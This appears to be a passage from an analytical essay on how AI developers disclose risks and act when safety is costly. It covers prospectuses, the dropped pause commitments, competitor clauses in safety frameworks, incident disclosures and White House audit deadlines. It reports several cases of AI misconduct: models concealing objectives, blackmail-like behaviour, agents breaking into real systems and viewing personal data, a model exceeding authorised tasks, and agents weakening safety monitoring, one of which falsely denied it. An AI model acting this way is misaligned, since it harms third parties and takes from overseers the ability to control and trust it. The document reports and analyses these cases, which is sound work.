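Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech made the widest comparison of corporate statements. They took the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate results for all 1,000, they counted each randomly drawn company as nine. Early in 2026 they gathered annual reports, AI policies and similar documents, and used a language model to match passages to 24 categories of AI risk. A person then checked the result for every company and every risk. They counted a company as recognising a risk even if it described no response.

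Even by this lenient standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% interval: 54% to 70%). Among the 100, companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35). None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power in the hands of its owners, or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. The specialists whose judgements the study used for comparison placed both among the five most severe risks.

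The 13 general-purpose developers in this group acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few developers, a single company changes either percentage by about eight points, but a couple of coding errors could not explain the gap.

Saeri and colleagues cite research suggesting that when companies can choose what to disclose, they report threats to their own finances and neglect costs that fall on other people. That would explain the silence about misalignment. Another possible explanation is that companies have had lawyers and written policies on discrimination for decades, while misalignment is a newer concern that few laws address. The result for weapons and cyberattacks is harder to interpret because the category ranges from malware to nuclear and biological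 weapons. A bank that mentioned AI-assisted hackers would have been counted as acknowledging one of the gravest risks on the list.

The study's main limit is that it covers only listed companies, which at the time left out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual models and often discuss deception and loss of control. They counted a subsidiary's documents only if these clearly represented the parent company's position, which matters for Google DeepMind. The 15% therefore reflects what parent companies put in their corporate documents, and a developer could have written about misalignment at length elsewhere. The researchers invited corrections, but 16 of the 173 companies that received their emails replied.

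### Which developers talk about extinction

OpenAI has published some of the industry's starkest statements about risk. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that some people in the field thought the dangers were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". Google DeepMind uses more technical language, but in April 2025 its researchers published a long paper on how to prevent advanced AI from severely harming humanity through misuse or misalignment. Anthropic's leaders have also written extensively about the subject.

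Meta and Nvidia sound quite different. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." When Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta was pursuing superintelligence, he devoted a couple of sentences to "novel safety concerns". The safety framework Meta had published that February covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further and said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative".

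Microsoft has changed its tone. Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" in 2023, but in November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer for how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than people. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and had written a book of warnings before Microsoft hired him, so the new tone may reflect his own views more than a change in the company's business. But the business had also changed, since Microsoft was by then free to build its own frontier models.

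Commercial interest could explain why AI companies differ in what they say about risk, since Nvidia loses from anything that slows down all its customers and young labs gain from seeming important. But OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia and Meta, were founded by people worried about AI risk. Because the labs with worried founders are also the young ones, the pattern can't show whether commercial interest or the founders' concern matters more.

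The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, tries to score such differences in its AI Safety Index. One indicator covers how openly a company and its leaders discuss extreme risks. In July 2025 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. They did not grade Nvidia or Microsoft. The order roughly matches how openly the companies talk about risk, but the grades also reflect testing and governance, and they come from an organisation that campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

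### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The risk factors, which list what could go wrong for investors, begin on page 26.

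The chapter takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mills puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But length is a poor measure of candour. The second-longest chapter in Mills' comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that does not face accusations of endangering humanity.

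ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's key sentence about extinction in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and adds that regulators, policymakers and people in the industry have raised them too. They are concerned that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users do not apply appropriate safeguards. In this sentence, Anthropic reports the concerns without saying whether it shares them. It gives no probability and does not mention Claude. Some coverage made the claim considerably stronger. According to ABC News' own subheading, Anthropic said that "its products" could pose an existential risk.

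Anthropic was much more direct about what has already happened. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have got around its safeguards before and may do so again. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". According to Mills, Anthropic also admitted that models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. Four of them got into real outside systems during security tests, and one used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then looked at somebody's personal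 information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Securities law probably explains much of this contrast. A company is liable if its registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. American courts have also let shareholders sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had occurred, as an appeals court did in 2021 in a case about a data leak at Google. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to be plain about the break-ins. But an estimate of the chance of extinction is an opinion, and no rule requires a company to give one. Companies also have reasons not to, since a low figure would be hard to defend if internal messages contained higher ones, and a high figure could discourage people from buying shares.

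The law also explains why the harms appear mainly as problems for Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the company covers catastrophe, lost jobs, rogue agents and concentrated power, but counts them as possible costs to itself and not to the people who would suffer them. The company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes an example from page 28, where Anthropic says that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic then warns that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected".

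Anthropic's warning about its insurance comes close to addressing the public's concerns as well as investors'. In a passage that Nolan quotes, the company warned of a gap in its insurance, saying that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the harm. This is the situation in Shavell's model of firms that can't pay for the damage they cause.

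Amodei writes about the same subjects very differently in his essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote in the first person that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He also listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that "AI deployed at scale" could concentrate power and wealth, without saying who would deploy it.

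Mills had good reason to call the filing candid, since few companies tell prospective shareholders that their main product may be learning to deceive its inspectors. Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The filing is indeed muted compared with what Anthropic's staff say elsewhere, at least about extinction. Someone who read only its sentence about concerns would not guess that Amodei and Hubinger both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. On extinction, *s* for investors is well below *b* for some of the people who run the company.

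The warning was nevertheless in the document at least four weeks before the public filing, so it was not a late response to the press. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported the phrase on September 29.

Investors did not seem to mind the warning. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on November 19, the first day of trading. This is weak evidence about whether investors believed the warning. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction gains nothing by buying another company's shares instead, because extinction would make those worthless too. Extinction may be the risk that a company can disclose with the least harm to its share price, and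 an admission that customers were leaving would have hurt the price far more.

An OpenAI prospectus would be the best comparison. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's listing, and raised the question of how the lawyers on both offerings would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Altman has described the danger in terms as strong as Amodei's. If OpenAI's lawyers also present the danger only as a concern other people have raised, the muted wording will look like a result of securities law. If they omit the danger, Anthropic will look franker than it does now.

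### The warnings of autumn 2026

The prospectus came out when people in the industry were voicing more alarm about AI than ever before. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) paraphrases Altman and other OpenAI leaders as saying early in September that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), it was new for important staff who were staying at Anthropic to publicly endorse the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

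Amodei argued for slowing down in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ortutay reports that he also warned that month that within six to 12 months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. This warning is unusually easy to check because the period ends in September 2027 and outside testers could investigate what models can do before anything goes wrong, which isn't possible with a claim like a 10% chance of extinction. Altman raised AI risk at the United Nations.

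The practical question was who would slow down first. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) whatever its rivals do, but will do the rest of what it calls pacing only if the whole industry joins in.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the leading developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

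Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ]

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If the probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. Better models score lower, so a limit would presumably require companies to show their safeguards before going below a set perplexity. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training.

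Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text. A company could stop just above the floor and put all its effort into this later stage, where models also learn to exploit flaws in how people grade them.

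The objection is good on technical grounds. It is also what one would expect from a company that doesn't want a rival to choose the measure, since any single measure favours the developers who get the most ability per point. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, which counts somewhat in his favour because it gave competitors information and made the disagreement easier for outsiders to follow. Neither company offered to stop while they argued.

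### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics of these warnings make several charges, some much better supported than others. Alexander's evidence of earlier and independent warnings refutes the crudest charge, that the companies invented the danger. A subtler charge is that the companies sincerely believe in the danger and now use that belief to sell things.

The prospectus provides a rough test of that version. If talk of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic should have put it prominently in the document it used to ask them for $81 billion. Instead the company attributed the idea to other people and gave no probability for it. In their letter to shareholders, which Ortutay quotes, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The letter promotes Anthropic as a responsible company, with fear only in the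 background. The test is imperfect, because lawyers would also have toned down a frightening sales pitch.

A reputation for responsibility has commercial value. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and The State of AI argues that warning of the danger has set Anthropic's brand apart for years. The reputation also attracts staff. Coxon joined earlier in 2026 because of it, then left and told the press that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect from competition. The charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing is therefore true in a limited sense, since they help it recruit and win customers. But they also attract the employees most likely to denounce the company when it falls short, which a company issuing warnings purely as marketing would want to avoid.

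Public warnings also carry legal risk. Chakravorti found that Anthropic lists its statements about the dangers of AI among its risk factors because they "may be used against us in litigation". Securities rules also restrict publicity before a share offering, so lawyers usually want executives to talk less in the months when Amodei was talking more. Critics can fairly reply that the warnings came just before the largest fundraising in Anthropic's history, as they would if they were meant as advertising. But they also came just after a summer in which the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have alarmed a sincere executive.

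Kayser-Bril makes the second charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, in an article for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions. Some of the evidence fits this charge. In August 2026 Amodei softened his predictions about lost jobs, and in September his warnings about catastrophe grew more urgent. Anthropic wrote little in its prospectus about everyday harms such as overreliance, although it included job losses and concentrated power. Only three of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged inequality or unemployment as an AI risk, and none acknowledged concentrated power. The charge doesn't fit the 13 listed developers at all, since they write about discrimination and hardly ever about misalignment.

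Warnings about existential risk from AI do not seem to distract the public from its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025, in which some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. A legislative committee with little time might respond differently. There is also little direct evidence that companies intend these warnings as a distraction.

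David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups. Huang had said something similar that June, when he summed up Amodei's position as a belief that AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a strong answer to the charge as Sacks put it, because those requirements don't apply to start-ups below the threshold.

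It is a weaker answer to a different kind of capture, in which a company replaces strict rules with mild ones that it helped to write. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, then before Congress. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company might honestly prefer one national rule to differing state rules, but a developer that warns of catastrophe and then drafts a law to displace existing protections is doing roughly what the theory of capture predicts. Sacks feared that Anthropic's campaign would produce too much regulation. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, objects that such a law would require too little, and the evidence supports his complaint better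 than Sacks's.

Alexander's defence is weakest against the charge that the warnings change nothing. Altman, Brockman and Amodei ask for limits that would bind everyone, but a company in a race would do that whether it was frightened or calculating. In September Amodei asked the world to slow down the use of AI models to build better models. By Mowshowitz's account, this process, called "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors in its October prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at it.

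## What AI developers do when safety costs them money

How AI companies acted when caution was expensive helps show whether their warnings affect what they do. Conduct is harder to fake than words, but a company that cared only about profit would also withhold some faulty models and admit to some accidents. A cautious step is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity when an indifferent company would be less likely to take it. If a sincere company would take the step nine times in ten and an indifferent one six times in ten, seeing a company take it multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 1.5. If the indifferent company would take it one time in ten, seeing it multiplies the odds by nine.

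### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of safeguards that models needed once they could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. A pause could cost an AI company a great deal of money, but in 2023 the need for one seemed far off.

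Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third level so that the company no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that the biological and chemical threats in question were more likely to come from users who tricked the model than from thieves, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may well be right, but loosening the standard so soon before a release invites suspicion.

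On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished.
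- Politicians had turned against regulation.
- No company could build some of the stronger safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor repeats in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

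Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the required safeguards, and it withdrew that promise as the situation approached. This weakens the argument about impossible safeguards, which otherwise sounds the most persuasive. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

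Anthropic gained the freedom to keep training models while its business grew quickly. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and its annualised revenue reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. But it gave up some of its reputation for keeping its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that people easily got the impression that the policy bound the company, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

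Dropping the promise counts against Anthropic's caution, though the company was candid about it. An indifferent company would also have dropped the promise, but it would have had little reason to explain itself at such length. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the change but thinks breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them. A single careless rival close behind would therefore release Anthropic from both commitments.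 As in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the company promises caution where it has the least to lose by it. Delaying would still be a real sacrifice, because a clear lead in models that can replace a whole research staff would be worth a great deal. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

### Rules that depend on competitors

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They still graded Anthropic's safety framework highest, at B−, ahead of OpenAI's (C+), Google DeepMind's (C) and Meta's (C−). The grades compare how thorough the frameworks are, so a company can break its most important promise and still rank first.

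Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the seven reviewers share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk. Krueger, who defended the companies' sincerity in Canada, was one of them. These shared worries are a reason to discount the marks, but anyone can check how the pledges changed by comparing versions.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found clauses about rivals, explicit or implied, in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025.

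| Company | Date | What the framework allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones (replaced in February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adopting its protocols only if others do. It cut this line in September 2025 but could still relax security if similar public models have less |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counting a model as critical only if the threat could not occur without that particular model |
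| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |

Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk itself. OpenAI argued that other developers' safeguards can achieve less when a rival is reckless. Both arguments are reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a pathogen, an equally capable model that refuses to explain it may save few lives, and it will frustrate biologists who have legitimate reasons to ask.

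### How total risk can rise while each release adds little

Companies call the risk that a model adds to some baseline its *marginal risk*. Williams and colleagues think this is usually sensible to measure, for instance against a world without the model or against the models of 2023. Those baselines are fixed, but a baseline made of rivals' latest models changes whenever a rival releases a new one.

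Suppose the riskiest model on the market carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and every company considers a new model acceptable if it is at most a tenth riskier than that. If each company uses its full allowance, the *n*th release carries a risk of

1% × 1.1ⁿ

The first release carries a 1.1% risk, the eighth 2.1% and the twenty-fifth 10.8%. Each company can truthfully say that its release added little risk. An absolute risk limit of 2% would have stopped the eighth release.

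OpenAI's clause has a brake, because the company must stay safer than the rival it is following. With perfect information, risk could never climb this way. But suppose OpenAI aims for 95% of a rival's risk and overestimates that risk by a fifth. It then releases a model with

0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14

times the rival's risk, and if the rival reasons in the same way, risk climbs faster than before. An error in this direction is likely. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, Williams and colleagues point out, and they may exaggerate their models' abilities in public, so rivals look more dangerous than they are. People who work for one company also have the usual reasons to overrate its own safeguards. None of the frameworks explained how the company would make the comparison.

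Some risks grow as companies release more models, even when no model is more dangerous than its rivals. If a chatbot with 100 million users lacks certain safeguards and seriously harms one user in 100,000, it harms 1,000 people. A second company that removes the same safeguards from a chatbot with as many users harms another 1,000. The chance of losing control also increases with the number of models, as Häggström pointed out, and it increases further if escaped models can help each other.

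Total risk from misuse stays the same only if the would-be attacker knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. They also note that European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones for the opposite purpose, to ensure that the new ones are at least as safe. A regulator would probably not let an airline reduce safety because a competitor had a worse record.

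### Models and contracts the companies gave up

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, in a market where a developer can lose its lead in that time.

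Critics see such restraint as advertising, and Anthropic did raise $65 billion in May while its strongest model was still off the open market. But unlike the alarm about GPT-2 in 2019, the claim was soon checked by outsiders. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less evidence that it was much better in practice at discovering them.

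It is less clear how much the delay protected anyone. In a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A company indifferent to outsiders might have sold the model at once, since most of the damage from hacking would have fallen on strangers, but it might also have delayed the release for the publicity. The restriction is moderate evidence that Anthropic will accept some cost to protect outsiders.

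OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is weaker evidence of that kind. Reuters reported on September 28 that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for perhaps two to six weeks and lost whatever it had spent on the shelved model.

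But businesses do not want an agent that lies to them and goes beyond its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might well have held the model back too. The timing was also convenient. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published the day before, reported that both companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Still, the case shows that a failed alignment test can stop a launch at OpenAI, which outsiders could not have known before.

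Anthropic's dispute with the US military is harder to explain as good business. In late February 2026, within days of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because Amodei had refused to remove safeguards from its model, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Anthropic sued, but a judge let the blacklisting stand, SAN reports. The company's limits concern domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military work and were seeking defence partnerships, so it is fairly clear that a company indifferent to such uses would have removed the safeguards.

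Anthropic may have won some admirers among customers and recruits, but it could not have counted on them to make up for a hostile government. It had also done some military work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money over limits on how customers use its models, but not that it will slow its development of them.

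### How the companies disclosed accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computers. Meta had followed by August 6, and Google confirmed its own case in September. This looks like the unravelling in Grossman's theory, where one seller's disclosure makes the others' silence suspicious. Another possible explanation is that each company searched its records only after hearing about a rival's accident.

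Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four cases in which it had told models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. It could have blamed the error alone, but it judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic sells agents to businesses, so it had little to gain from saying this. However, it was also about to sell shares, and omitting such a finding from its prospectus could have been costly.

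OpenAI was slow to disclose more cases. It had published 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, *Fortune* reported. In one, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*. OpenAI may have known about the breach for about three months without telling the government, or its monitoring may have missed it for that long.

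OpenAI's lapses in safety monitoring may have had a cause other than indifference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal monitoring with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR reported in October that reinforcement learning runs had gone unmonitored when the testing began. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models. On October 20 it also volunteered that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring, that one had falsely denied doing so, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. A company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to volunteer this information.

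Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the charge of distraction to the Associated Press. The AP's story lists hacking incidents among the subjects the companies would find less comfortable than existential risk. The charge fits the Medicare delay better than the rest of the record, since much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents they haven't heard about. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably doesn't cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

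### Lobbying and election money

Companies that call for regulation in speeches have had several chances to support specific bills. The most demanding of these bills was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

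OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. But Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency 15 months earlier, and Congress had passed nothing. In practice, OpenAI was choosing no law over a state law. A company that sincerely preferred a single national law would presumably still want a state law until Congress acted. In March 2025, OpenAI went further and asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

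Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After getting many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, also supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic's half-hearted support for SB 1047 is better evidence of sincerity than its enthusiasm for the milder SB 53 a year later, because SB 1047 would have cost it more. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic already had a framework and endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI also had a framework, but it asked California to treat developers that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's.

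The 2026 midterm elections made the differences clearer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money, not OpenAI's, to become one of the main early donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill. Brockman also signed the White House's AI accord for OpenAI and proposed limits on superintelligence with Altman, while the group worked against politicians who write binding rules. Meta had put about $65 million into its own campaign groups by February 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. After the vote, the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

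These donations were too small to be a sacrifice for either company. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $20 million in less than four hours, and Meta earns $65 million in about three. The donations are some evidence of which laws the donors want, but very little evidence of how much they would give up to get them. Anthropic's donations are at least consistent with its public statements. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments, and did not give Anthropic that advice.

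Another reason the calls for federal regulation in September 2026 were unlikely to cost developers money is that President Trump, who would have had to sign any law, was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. That is true, and those earlier requests are better evidence that it supports regulation than anything it said that month.

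### The auditors due by December 31

The US government's arrangements with AI developers have been voluntary. In August 2026 the leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed on a framework for government review of their models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the rules were private and that smaller developers objected.

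On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. They promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

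The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, "hire an external auditor" and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to convene the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

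Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays that auditor too, as Gujarat's factories did. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and an auditor could judge controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her objection is easy to verify. Fortune (2023) reported that seven companies' earlier voluntary pledges to the Biden administration also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

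Accounting and security firms know how to stay independent of clients but may know little about frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they often have personal ties to the people who build the models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Amodei gave METR as an example of an evaluator to embed in Anthropic, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

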